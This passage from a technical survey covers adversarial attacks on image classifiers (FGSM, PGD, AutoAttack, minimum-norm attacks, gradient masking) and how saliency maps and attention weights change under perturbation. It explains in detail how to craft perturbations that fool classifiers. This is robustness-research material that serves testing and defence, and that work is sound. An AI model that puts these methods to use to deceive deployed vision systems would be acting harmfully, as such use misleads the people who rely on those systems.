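Here α is the step size. The projection Π returns the picture to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Under ℓ∞, it does this separately for each pixel value. If a value was originally 100 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. With steps of 3, it might go to 103, 106 and then 109, which the projection changes to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come back down.

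Under ℓ2, the projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε, and the steps usually follow the gradient instead of its sign. The picture must also stay within the pixel range. According to Liang and colleagues, applying the two limits one after the other under ℓ2 at least guarantees a picture that satisfies both.

PGD often starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original picture. Carlini and his co-authors report that random starts can reduce the perturbation an attack needs by 10%, and that ten or more starts work well.

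The user still has to choose the step size and the number of steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) identifies PGD's fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss as two reasons it can overestimate robustness. It introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based on ratios between differences in the class scores. The others are FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and Square, a random search that needs no gradients.

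AutoAttack also has a fixed limit on the number of steps. When Liang and colleagues ran APGD and FAB for longer on images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the attacks often found their best perturbation after AutoAttack would have stopped them. The number of steps needed varied from image to image, and even the longer limits may have been too short for some.

### An exact answer for linear classifiers

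A linear classifier with two labels computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and chooses the label by whether the result is positive or negative. Risse and colleagues prove that the minimal adversarial distance is

$$\min\|\delta\|_p = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The denominator is the dual norm of w. This is the ℓ1 norm when the perturbation is measured in ℓ∞, the ℓ∞ norm when it is measured in ℓ1, and the ℓ2 norm when it is measured in ℓ2.

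To reach the boundary between the labels, a perturbation must change the score by |w·x + b|. Hölder's inequality limits the change that a perturbation can produce:

$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|\delta\|_p\,\|w\|_q$$

The perturbation's size must therefore be at least |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. Risse and colleagues construct a perturbation of exactly this size that reaches the boundary, so this is the minimum. In the ℓ∞ case, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, which equals the average size of the weights, m, times their number, n. A perturbation of size ε can therefore change w·x by at most ε × m × n, the expression given by Goodfellow and colleagues.

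Suppose a picture has two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = −2. The score is 1.8 + 1.6 − 2 = 1.4.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Minimal distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.4 / 7 = 0.20 | (−0.20, −0.20) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1.4 / 5 = 0.28 | (−0.168, −0.224) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.4 / 4 = 0.35 | (0, −0.35) |

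Each perturbation brings the score to zero, so any further change in the same direction changes the label. The ℓ∞ attack changes both pixels equally, while the ℓ1 attack changes only the pixel with the larger weight. The formula ignores the limits of the pixel range, so the true distance can be larger than the formula gives, but not smaller.

FGSM with a budget of 0.2 produces the same ℓ∞ perturbation. A budget of 0.1 lowers the score only to 0.7, so the label does not change. A budget of 0.3 lowers it to −0.7, which is further than needed to change the label.

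Deep networks have no such formula. Liang and colleagues note that integer programming can find the exact distance for some small networks, but researchers have to rely on bounds for larger ones.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack test whether a picture keeps its label at a given budget. A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It therefore needs a way to balance the perturbation's size against its success for each picture.

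The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that is large while the classifier still predicts the correct label. If the penalty has too little weight, the label doesn't change, and if it has too much, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the right weight on each picture. Risse and colleagues got better results by increasing the search steps from 5 to 10.

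The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor (2021) introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, adjusts the permitted size during the attack instead. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper on tuning FMN's settings, the attack starts with no perturbation and an infinite limit. It then alternates between lowering the limit while the picture has a wrong label and moving the perturbation towards a wrong label within the current limit. For the cat photograph, FMN might first succeed at 9 grey levels, gradually lower the limit until the attack fails at 4, then raise the limit slightly and settle near 5.

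*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version, APGD-min, which combines this idea with AutoAttack's version of PGD. The attack sets its first limit with an estimate much like the formula for linear classifiers, using the network's gradient in place of w. The limit shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far after a success and grows after a failure, with smaller adjustments as the attack goes on. The step size changes in proportion to the limit, and at intervals the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example.

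One run of a minimum-norm attack is enough to measure accuracy at many budgets, because it gives a distance for each picture. If the distances for five pictures are 1, 3, 5, 9 and 14 grey levels, accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4 and 40% at a budget of 8. PGD needs a separate run for each budget or, as Carlini and colleagues suggest, a binary search over budgets for each picture. Fixed-budget attacks remain competitive at the budget they target. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, combinations of minimum-norm attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing, but on all 13 under ℓ2.

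The two kinds of attack also differ in how confident they leave the network. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network often ends up confident in the wrong label. A minimum-norm attack ends at an image that the network scores almost equally for two labels. Saliency maps and internal representations may differ between the resulting images for this reason alone.

A perturbation just large enough to change the label is also fragile. Pintor and her co-authors re-examined a defence that compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it. The original test used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, on the network without the compression step. Most of the perturbations that fooled this network failed against the complete system.

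### Why errors make a classifier look more robust

If an attack changes a label with a perturbation of size 6, the minimal adversarial distance is at most 6. If the attack fails at a budget of 8, the minimal distance may be more than 8, or the attack may have missed a successful perturbation within that budget. An attack can therefore give only an upper bound on the minimal distance. Measured robust accuracy is either correct or too high, apart from sampling error due to the limited number of test pictures.

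Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, and the true distance lies between it and the upper bound from an attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* calls certification sound but much harder. Carlini and colleagues add that a certificate usually covers only the pictures tested.

Combining attacks picture by picture can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose that a classifier makes no errors without an attack, and that two attacks each fool it on 40% of the pictures. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but if the attacks succeed on entirely different pictures, the classifier is robust on at most 20%.

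Scionis and colleagues used the upper bound to save computation. They attacked one network with 4,000 queries per picture (a query is one forward or backward pass through the network) and a second network with 12,000. The first network already had lower accuracy at every perturbation size, and more queries could only reduce it further, so they could reject that network early. This is a sound way to predict the result of the full test, but the second network's accuracy is also only an upper bound. A stronger attack might lower it too, perhaps by more than it lowers the first network's.

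### Flat lines that come from the settings

A sweep repeats an attack at a series of budgets, and settings that work at a small budget may fail at a large one. Suppose someone runs PGD at budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels, each time taking ten steps of one level from the original picture. No pixel value can move by more than 10 levels, so the attacks at 16 and 32 are identical and give the same accuracy. If the sweep included every budget, accuracy would fall until the budget reached 10 and then stay flat, as if larger perturbations did no more damage.

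A random start makes this problem harder to see. At a budget of 32, a pixel may start 32 levels below its original value even though the loss would be highest 32 levels above it. Ten steps raise it only to 22 levels below, and much of the final perturbation is still random noise.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks with a step size of 1 (presumably one grey level) usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. A sweep up to 32/255 may need four times as many steps.

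Tying the step size to the budget removes the ceiling but can make the steps too coarse. If each step is a quarter of the budget, a budget of 32 means steps of 8 levels, which may be too large to land in a small region where the classifier gives the wrong label. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. This check is most important at the largest budgets in a sweep.

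### Scaling a perturbation or computing a new one

An experimenter can vary the size of a perturbation by computing it once and multiplying it by 0.5, 1, 2 and so on, or by running a new attack at each budget.

For a linear classifier under ℓ∞, scaling down a perturbation gives the same result as computing a new one at the smaller size, because the best direction is the same at every size. In a deep network, the best direction can change with size. A perturbation computed at 8 levels and then halved may leave the label unchanged, even though a different perturbation of 4 levels would change it.

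Scaling up a perturbation can also bring the correct label back. Suppose that along one direction, a classifier labels an image of a cat as a toaster between 3 and 6 levels, and as a cat again beyond 6. The classifier is then wrong at 4 levels and right at 8. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a budget of 8 still permits the change of 4.

An FGSM sweep counts as scaling a single perturbation, even if the software reruns the attack for each budget. The gradient is computed at the original image and doesn't depend on ε, so only the multiplier changes. If accuracy under FGSM rises with the budget, it is because the larger steps overshoot the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, not because the classifier has become more robust.

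Scaling is still useful for studying how a saliency map or an internal representation changes. The direction stays fixed until pixel values reach the end of their range, so any change up to that point is due to size. Running a new attack at each budget may change both size and direction, but it is necessary for estimating robust accuracy.

### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the classifier's gradients are useless to it. This problem, called gradient masking, makes adversarial perturbations harder to find by following the gradient but does not remove any of them.

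The classic example is defensive distillation, a training method that reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% in early tests. However, the method makes the final probabilities so extreme that the computer can no longer calculate a useful gradient. An attack that uses the class scores before softmax avoids this problem.

Gradients can also be too noisy to follow, in which case an attacker can average the loss over many random variations. If a network includes a step that has no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can use the real compression to compute the label but treat the compression as leaving the picture unchanged when computing the gradient. Adversarial training that uses only FGSM can cause masking as well, because the network may learn to have misleading gradients near the training pictures and then do well only against FGSM.

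Pintor and colleagues repeated the published tests of several defences on 100 images each, identified what had gone wrong with the attacks, and fixed it. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST.

| Defence | Main problem | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score ratios | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients vanish | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
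| k-winners-take-all | Very noisy gradients | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Gradients change at every query | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep neural rejection | Attack did not converge | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The percentages are robust accuracies, so lower numbers mean a better attack. Neither version of APGD was reliable against every defence. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 was enough to break the ensemble diversity defence, without a new kind of attack.

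### Checking the attack

Because failed attacks look like robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that don't require knowing the true answer:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- A larger budget should never reduce the success rate.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, and attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't. The reverse suggests gradient masking.
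- With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image into the same solid grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If a plot of accuracy against budget levels off above 10%, the attack has failed.

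*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020), which proposes a defence, reports such checks. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size succeeded on every picture, attacks that used gradients did better than those that didn't, and the loss under FGSM rose steadily with the perturbation size. Passing these checks makes an evaluation more credible, but Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all.

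Programming errors can also make an attack fail. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular software libraries returned the last picture the attack reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier and the last one did not. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built *AttackBench* partly to avoid this problem. Their software records every query and keeps the best adversarial example, whatever the attack returns. It also gives each attack the same maximum number of queries, since some attacks use several per step. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results. They judge each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found, which is still only an upper bound on the smallest one that would fool the classifier.

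A failed check does not show how far off the measured robust accuracy is. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without any size limit on six published robust classifiers, using ten pictures for each. Without a limit the attack should always succeed, but it failed on some pictures for all six. It failed on all ten for a classifier by Stutz and colleagues, which had a measured robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier by a group with Stutz as first author at 0% under AutoAttack with the same budget. If both tests used the same network in the same way, the 90% came entirely from a failed attack. For another of the six, by Rebuffi and colleagues, the attack failed on four or five of the ten pictures, and the measured robust accuracy was 64% or 65%. The 2026 test gives 61.9% for a classifier listed under Rebuffi's name, a difference that could be chance in a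 sample of 100 pictures.

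## What saliency maps show as the perturbation grows

Researchers often compare saliency maps of the original and attacked pictures to find out why an attack succeeded. The maps tend to differ more as the perturbation grows, but they can also differ when the classifier makes no error and hardly differ when it does. So if the highlighted area moves from a cat to the sofa behind it, the classifier may not have made the error because it relied on the sofa.

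### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

An input-gradient map shows how sensitive a class score is to each pixel value. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, define the importance of entry j as

$$I_j(x,c)=\frac{|\partial S_c(x)/\partial x_j|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i|}$$

where S_c is the score of class c before softmax. Dividing by the total makes the values add up to one, so doubling every gradient leaves the map unchanged. A colour pixel has three gradients, which researchers merge by adding their absolute values or keeping only the largest.

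Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and they can be erratic. Many classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The simplest such networks divide the space of possible images into small regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The gradient consists of these weights, so it stays constant inside a region and jumps at the border. A perturbation too small to change the label can still cross a border, and a larger one will usually cross more of them. Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility of gradient maps in much the same way.

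Grad-CAM works with the feature maps of an inner layer, usually the last convolutional one:

$$H^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{u\in\Omega}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_u^k}$$

Here A^k is the kth feature map and Ω is the set of positions in it. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in each feature map to get that map's weight α. It then adds up the weighted feature maps, replaces negative values with zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In a ResNet-18 with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps are 7 by 7, so each value represents a square 32 pixels wide. This is too coarse to show whether the cat's left or right eye mattered more.

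### Scoring the change between two maps

Suppose a map has four pixels in a row, with importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 before the attack and 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 after it. Common scores give quite different impressions of this change:

| Score | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | How well the pixels' ranks agree, from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed) | 0.6 |
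| Kendall's tau | Share of pixel pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order | 0.33 |
| Top-k overlap | Share of the k most important pixels that stay in the top k | 0% for k = 1, 100% for k = 2 |
| Shift of the centre | Distance between the average positions, weighted by importance | 0.2 pixels |

Rank correlations count every pixel equally, so in a photograph that is mostly background, they depend largely on the order of pixels that hardly matter. The position of the map's centre does not reveal whether the map has spread out evenly in all directions, because the centre then stays in place.

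Some studies treat the maps as pictures and compare them with SSIM, a measure of image similarity. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, an undated preprint by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, also compares the maps after blurring them slightly, so that importance moving to a neighbouring pixel counts as a small change. For a ResNet-50 that classified skin lesions, gradient maps of original and attacked pictures had an average SSIM of 0.29 and a blurred score of 0.75, where the maximum for both is 1. The attacks changed the fine detail of the maps much more than the general area they highlighted.

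### What happens when the prediction flips

A saliency map explains the score of one class. Most software uses the predicted class unless the user chooses another, so if an attack changes the prediction, the maps from before and after the attack explain different classes, which makes them hard to compare.

In a hypothetical network, the last layer has two feature maps with four positions each. One responds to ears and the other to upholstery. The cat score is the sum of the ear map and the sofa score is the sum of the upholstery map, so Grad-CAM produces the ear map for cat and the upholstery map for sofa. In the original picture, the ear map has a 6 at the top left and the upholstery map has a 4 at the bottom right, with zeros elsewhere. The attack changes the 6 to 4.5 and the 4 to 5.5.

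| Picture | Cat score | Sofa score | Prediction | Grad-CAM for the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | Cat | Top left only |
| Attacked | 4.5 | 5.5 | Sofa | Bottom right only |

The highlighted area has jumped across the picture because the software explained the cat class first and the sofa class second. The cat map is still at the top left and the sofa map is still at the bottom right. Only their strengths have changed, so the jump doesn't show that the attack drew the network's attention from the cat to the sofa.

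As the perturbation budget grows, more predictions flip, and each flip switches the predicted-class saliency map to a different class. The average change in these maps therefore rises even if the map for each class stays the same. A plot of map change against perturbation size then partly reflects the drop in accuracy.

An experimenter should compute separate maps for the true class and the wrong class, on both the original and the attacked picture, and should separate the results for pictures whose label flipped from those for pictures whose label did not. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) does part of this. It draws every Grad-CAM map for the attacker's target class and interprets successful and failed attacks separately. After a failed attack, the map shows which regions support the target class, though too weakly to change the label. The paper treats the maps as qualitative illustrations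 that don't establish what caused the prediction.

Separating the groups creates a smaller problem, because the flipped group contains mostly easily attacked pictures at a small budget and gains harder ones as the budget grows. Following the same pictures at every budget avoids mistaking this change in membership for a change in the maps.

The experiment also needs a comparison with random noise of the same size, because otherwise a change that any noise would cause can look like an effect of the attack. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits and compared several kinds of explanation. The class probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, some dramatically. Ghorbani and colleagues use random noise as a baseline, moving every pixel up or down by ε at random.

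### PGD and few-pixel attacks

Kotyan and Vargas drew saliency maps for the predicted, true and wrong classes, which makes their study more informative than most. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they compared PGD with a black-box attack that makes large changes to a few pixels.

Under PGD, the input-gradient maps for both the true and the wrong class became diffuse, with importance spread around the original region. The Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, however, stayed in the same region, because the wrong-class map came to resemble the original true-class map while the true-class map was badly distorted. The network therefore drew its evidence for the wrong label from roughly the same region it had used to identify the true class.

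The few-pixel attack, by contrast, either drew the maps for the wrongly predicted class towards the altered pixels or pushed them away. The maps for the true class changed very little.

Kotyan and Vargas conclude that adversarial examples divert a network's attention, as shown by saliency maps, to another part of the image. Some of their few-pixel results fit this conclusion, but their PGD results count against it as a general explanation, because the label changed while the Grad-CAM region did not move. The evidence is also thin. They judged the maps by eye, and they neither stated a perturbation budget nor tested a range of budgets, so the study can't show how the effects depend on size. The few-pixel and PGD attacks also differ in norm and in what the attacker knows, and either difference could explain the contrasting results.

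Another difficulty is that their formulas differentiate the probabilities after softmax, and a probability very close to 0 or 1 has a gradient close to zero. The collapse of the true-class map may therefore partly reflect the network's high confidence in the wrong label after PGD. Maps based on the scores before softmax might have looked less damaged.

### Faces, skin lesions and chest X-rays

In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) measured how saliency maps changed at four attack sizes. They trained five CNNs to recognise 50 people, computed FGSM perturbations on one of them (ResNet50) and applied these to all five. Map change is (1 − SSIM)/2, so 0 means identical maps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, attack sizes of 0.01 and 0.1 are about 2.6 and 26 grey levels. The accuracies are for pictures without an extra preprocessing step,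 which made little difference to the pattern.

| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.1 | Map change at 0.01 | Map change at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ResNet50 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| ResNet101 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Inception v3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Xception | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% | 0.16 | 0.28 |

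The maps changed in all five networks, but the numbers don't support Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion very well that networks fail because the regions taking part in the decision shift. At a perturbation of 0.01, no network had lost even half a percentage point of accuracy, yet the maps had already changed by between a third and three quarters of the amount they reached at 0.1. Most of these changes cannot have caused errors, because there were hardly any new errors. At 0.1, the maps of ResNet50 and Inception v3 had changed by almost the same amount, although one network was right 71% of the time and the other 25%.

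FGSM keeps the same direction at every size, so the maps within each network change more because the perturbation is larger. The study has no random-noise comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the change depends on the perturbation being adversarial. The results also combine images whose predicted class changed with images whose predicted class stayed the same, and the paper doesn't state which class the maps explain.

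Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a case in which Grad-CAM maps stayed the same while accuracy collapsed. Wasserman used PGD to attack two CNN designs on photographs of skin lesions, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Each design had a version with "soft attention", a block that emphasises parts of the feature maps and is unrelated to self-attention between patches. For ResNet-50, the skin and retina maps did not visibly change under attack. The accuracy of the skin classifier without soft attention fell from 90.5% on clean pictures to 0% at a budget of 0.01.

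Maps of medical images are not generally stable. In the same study, the skin and retina maps of the other design, InceptionResNetV2, changed greatly, and many were "nearly inverted". Its X-ray maps changed less. For ResNet-50 without soft attention, X-ray maps sometimes changed a lot, but only when the attack succeeded. This would be expected if the software drew the maps for the predicted class, but Wasserman doesn't say whether it did.

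ResNet-50 had stable maps on skin lesions and unstable ones on faces, so architecture alone does not determine stability. The studies also used different attacks and judged change differently, with Wasserman inspecting a selected sample by eye. The design of the last layer may matter too. The plain ResNet-50 averaged each feature map before computing the class scores, while the plain InceptionResNetV2 gave every position its own weight. Grad-CAM averages these weights over positions, so its maps may show less accurately how InceptionResNetV2 classified the images.

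### Recent sweeps

We found no 2025 or 2026 study that measures how saliency maps change at several budgets under ordinary misclassification attacks, with separate results for each class and for pictures whose predicted label flipped. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) varies the budget for a classifier designed to learn new classes from a few examples, but it shows Grad-CAM maps for only four pictures. The highlighted region starts to move at a budget of 0.20 for a sail, a dome and a piano, and the shift is clearer at 0.25 for all four, including a fishing reel. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.20 is 51 grey levels, far above the usual budgets. The classifier was built to withstand attacks, so an ordinary one might behave differently at much smaller budgets.

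Repetto and colleagues varied the perturbation size more systematically. They attacked pictures of skin lesions at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, using three CNNs and three transformers, and measured the change in the saliency maps with three scores. On all three scores, the maps moved further from the originals as the budget grew. But the attack was designed to alter the map while keeping the prediction the same, so the results don't show how far maps move when an attack causes an error.

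The sweep also covers only SmoothGrad for CNNs and AttnLRP for transformers, the methods that had held up best at 2/255. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of a picture, each with different random noise. AttnLRP traces a class score back through the network's layers. Because the sweep used a different method for each family, its results can't show whether transformers have more stable maps than CNNs.

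For ResNet-50, SSIM between SmoothGrad maps of the original and attacked pictures was 0.62 at 2/255. It was also 0.62 when the researchers only lowered the picture's contrast, and 0.61 after JPEG compression or added speckle noise. These different changes may have given similar scores because SmoothGrad is random, so even two maps of the same unaltered picture would differ. Comparing two such maps would show how much of the measured change comes from the method.

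### Does the network look in the wrong place?

Researchers have changed a classifier's saliency map while keeping its predicted label the same, and vice versa. Both should be hard to do if the classifier makes errors because it relies on the wrong part of the image.

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small ℓ∞ perturbations that changed the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. One version of their attack reduced the importance of the top pixels, another moved the map's centre as far as possible, and a third concentrated importance in a region chosen in advance. They tested 512 ImageNet pictures that a small CNN had classified correctly. In their examples at a budget of 8, the maps shifted to areas that a person would not consider relevant, though the labels stayed correct.

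Attacking a saliency map requires the gradient of a gradient. In a ReLU network, this second derivative is zero almost everywhere because the gradient is constant within each linear region. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU units with a smooth approximation to compute the perturbation, then confirmed that the perturbation also worked on the original network. An attack that skips this step may fail and make the maps look more stable than they are, much as gradient masking does for labels.

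*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that makes the classifier give the wrong label while the saliency map still looks normal. The attack minimises the sum of two losses within an ℓ∞ budget. One loss is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, and the other when the map matches one the attacker has chosen, such as the original picture's map. The attack worked against four kinds of map, including input gradients and CAM, a simpler forerunner of Grad-CAM.

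Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between prediction and interpretation. They argue that a map captures only part of what determines the label, so an attacker can change one and preserve the other. Their attacker knew which map method was in use. Perturbations that worked against one kind of map often failed against another, so a defender could compute several kinds and check whether they disagree.

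Both attacks were designed to change either the saliency map or the predicted label without changing the other, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary attacks. But they do show that a displaced map and an error don't always occur together. The skin classifier also shows this, since Wasserman's ordinary PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0% and left its maps apparently unchanged.

### Why maps may still carry a signal

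Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* that attacks that fool a classifier while barely changing its saliency map seem easy because earlier work checked the map of only one class. They prove that a successful attack must change the maps of the true class and the wrongly predicted class by at least a certain combined amount.

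The proof applies to maps whose values add up to the class score. CAM has this property, and so, approximately, do integrated gradients, which average the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. If the true class's score falls by 2, the values in its map must change by at least 2 in total. For the label to change, the wrong class must overtake the true class, so the fall in one score and the rise in the other must together cover the original gap. With I for a map, y for the true class, y′ for the wrong class and x′ for the attacked picture, this gives

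$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(S_y(x)-S_{y'}(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the perturbation, so a larger budget cannot let an attacker get below this minimum. Boopathy and colleagues also tried to hide the change in experiments, using attacks that made the classifier label a photograph of a monkey as "fish". An attack that preserved only the monkey map changed the fish map even more than ordinary PGD did. Trying to preserve both maps still left a large total change at every budget they tested.

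The inequality guarantees that a successful attack changes the strength of the maps, which follows directly from the change in scores, but not that it changes which parts of the picture they highlight. In the example with the cat and the sofa, each map changes by 1.5, so the left-hand side is 1.5 and the right-hand side is half of 6 − 4, or 1. The inequality holds even though both maps highlight the same places as before. Using it to detect an attack would also require the original picture, which a defender normally doesn't have.

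The paper's most useful numbers come from a test on handwritten digits. For each perturbation budget, the researchers used PGD to change the predicted label and a different attack to change the class activation map (CAM) of the true class. The table gives accuracy under PGD and Kendall's tau between the original and attacked maps. The adversarially trained network was trained with a budget of 0.3.

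| Budget | Standard training: accuracy | Standard training: tau | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.0% | 0.91 | 96.0% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.80 | 94.0% | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.37 | 92.5% | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0% | −0.09 | 89.0% | 0.86 |
| 0.35 | 0% | −0.09 | 1.0% | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0% | −0.09 | 0% | 0.14 |

With standard training, PGD caused errors on almost every digit at a perturbation size of 0.1, while even an attack aimed at the saliency map left most of the map's order intact. Large changes in the map needed bigger perturbations. With adversarial training, accuracy and map stability both fell sharply just beyond the training budget. The constant −0.09 for the standard network may mean that the map attack had stopped making progress, so larger changes could still be possible.

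On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD at 8/255 left the standard network with 4% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 7%. Attacks on the saliency map at the same budget gave correlations of 0.67 for the standard network and 0.88 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's maps were much more stable, even though its accuracy under PGD was almost as low.

Boopathy and colleagues then trained networks to keep their maps stable under attack, without the usual adversarial loss. One such network kept 79% accuracy on digits at a perturbation size of 0.3, while a version trained to stabilise only the true-class map kept 12.5%, so stabilising the maps of both classes evidently helps. On CIFAR-10, their best network of this kind reached 29% at 8/255, compared with 17% for their adversarially trained network. However, Mądry and colleagues had reached 50% with adversarial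 training at the same perturbation size, although against an attack with far fewer steps.

### How the training budget changes the maps

Adversarial training tends to make input-gradient maps clearer as well as more stable. To a first approximation, the worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the length of the loss's input gradient, so training against such perturbations penalises large gradients. Sensitivity to pixels that contribute little to the right answer adds to the gradient without much benefit, so training should reduce that sensitivity, which would make the maps clearer.

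Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, examined how the training budget affects saliency maps of skin lesions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,400 pictures from three classes, using a range of ℓ2 budgets. The budget limits the perturbations used in training, and the maps are for unattacked pictures. On pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, ℓ2 budgets of 4, 7 and 9, spread evenly, are about 2.6, 4.6 and 5.9 grey levels per entry.

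With standard training, the gradient maps looked noisy and matched the lesions poorly. They became clearer as the training budget rose, and at budgets of 4 and 7 they matched the lesions well. At 9, noise began to reappear. For one image, the map from a network trained with a budget of 1 highlighted mostly the hairs on the skin, while maps from networks trained with larger budgets highlighted the lesion.

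The best training budget depended on the picture and the type of map. A network trained at 4 gave fairly clear maps for three lesions and a noisy one for a fourth. Margeloiu and colleagues estimate that the best values usually lie between 3 and 5. Grad-CAM, however, looked best at 1.5, where it highlighted only the lesion, while networks trained at other budgets gave weight to the surrounding skin. Maps made by covering parts of the picture and measuring the drop in probability were best for the network trained at 4.5. The claim that adversarial training improves saliency maps is therefore incomplete without the training budget and the type of map.

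These are judgements by eye, on correctly classified pictures only. Networks that differed only in their random seed also produced noticeably different maps, so a reliable comparison would need several networks at each budget. A map that stays within the lesion looks sensible to a doctor, but that alone doesn't show the network used the lesion correctly.

A 2019 study of ordinary photographs by Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu, cited by Margeloiu and colleagues, similarly found that adversarially trained CNNs had more coherent SmoothGrad maps that followed the shapes of objects more closely. Linsley and colleagues found that training networks to match human importance maps can also make them harder to fool.

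A network can produce clear maps without being highly robust, though. Margeloiu and colleagues continued training the later layers of an adversarially trained network on unmodified images. This made the gradient maps less noisy and, in one version, raised ordinary accuracy by 3%, but they did not report how well the altered networks resisted attacks. They also cite work in which adversarially trained classifiers with low robustness had gradients good enough to generate realistic images.

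## How self-attention weights respond as the perturbation grows

Self-attention weights help produce the prediction, unlike saliency maps. For a single layer, the formula for the weights shows that they do not respond in proportion to the size of the perturbation. Small perturbations may hardly change the weights, while one large enough to close the gap between two scores can reverse the order of the corresponding weights.

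### From a perturbed token to a new weight

A self-attention block multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices, which gives the token a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes

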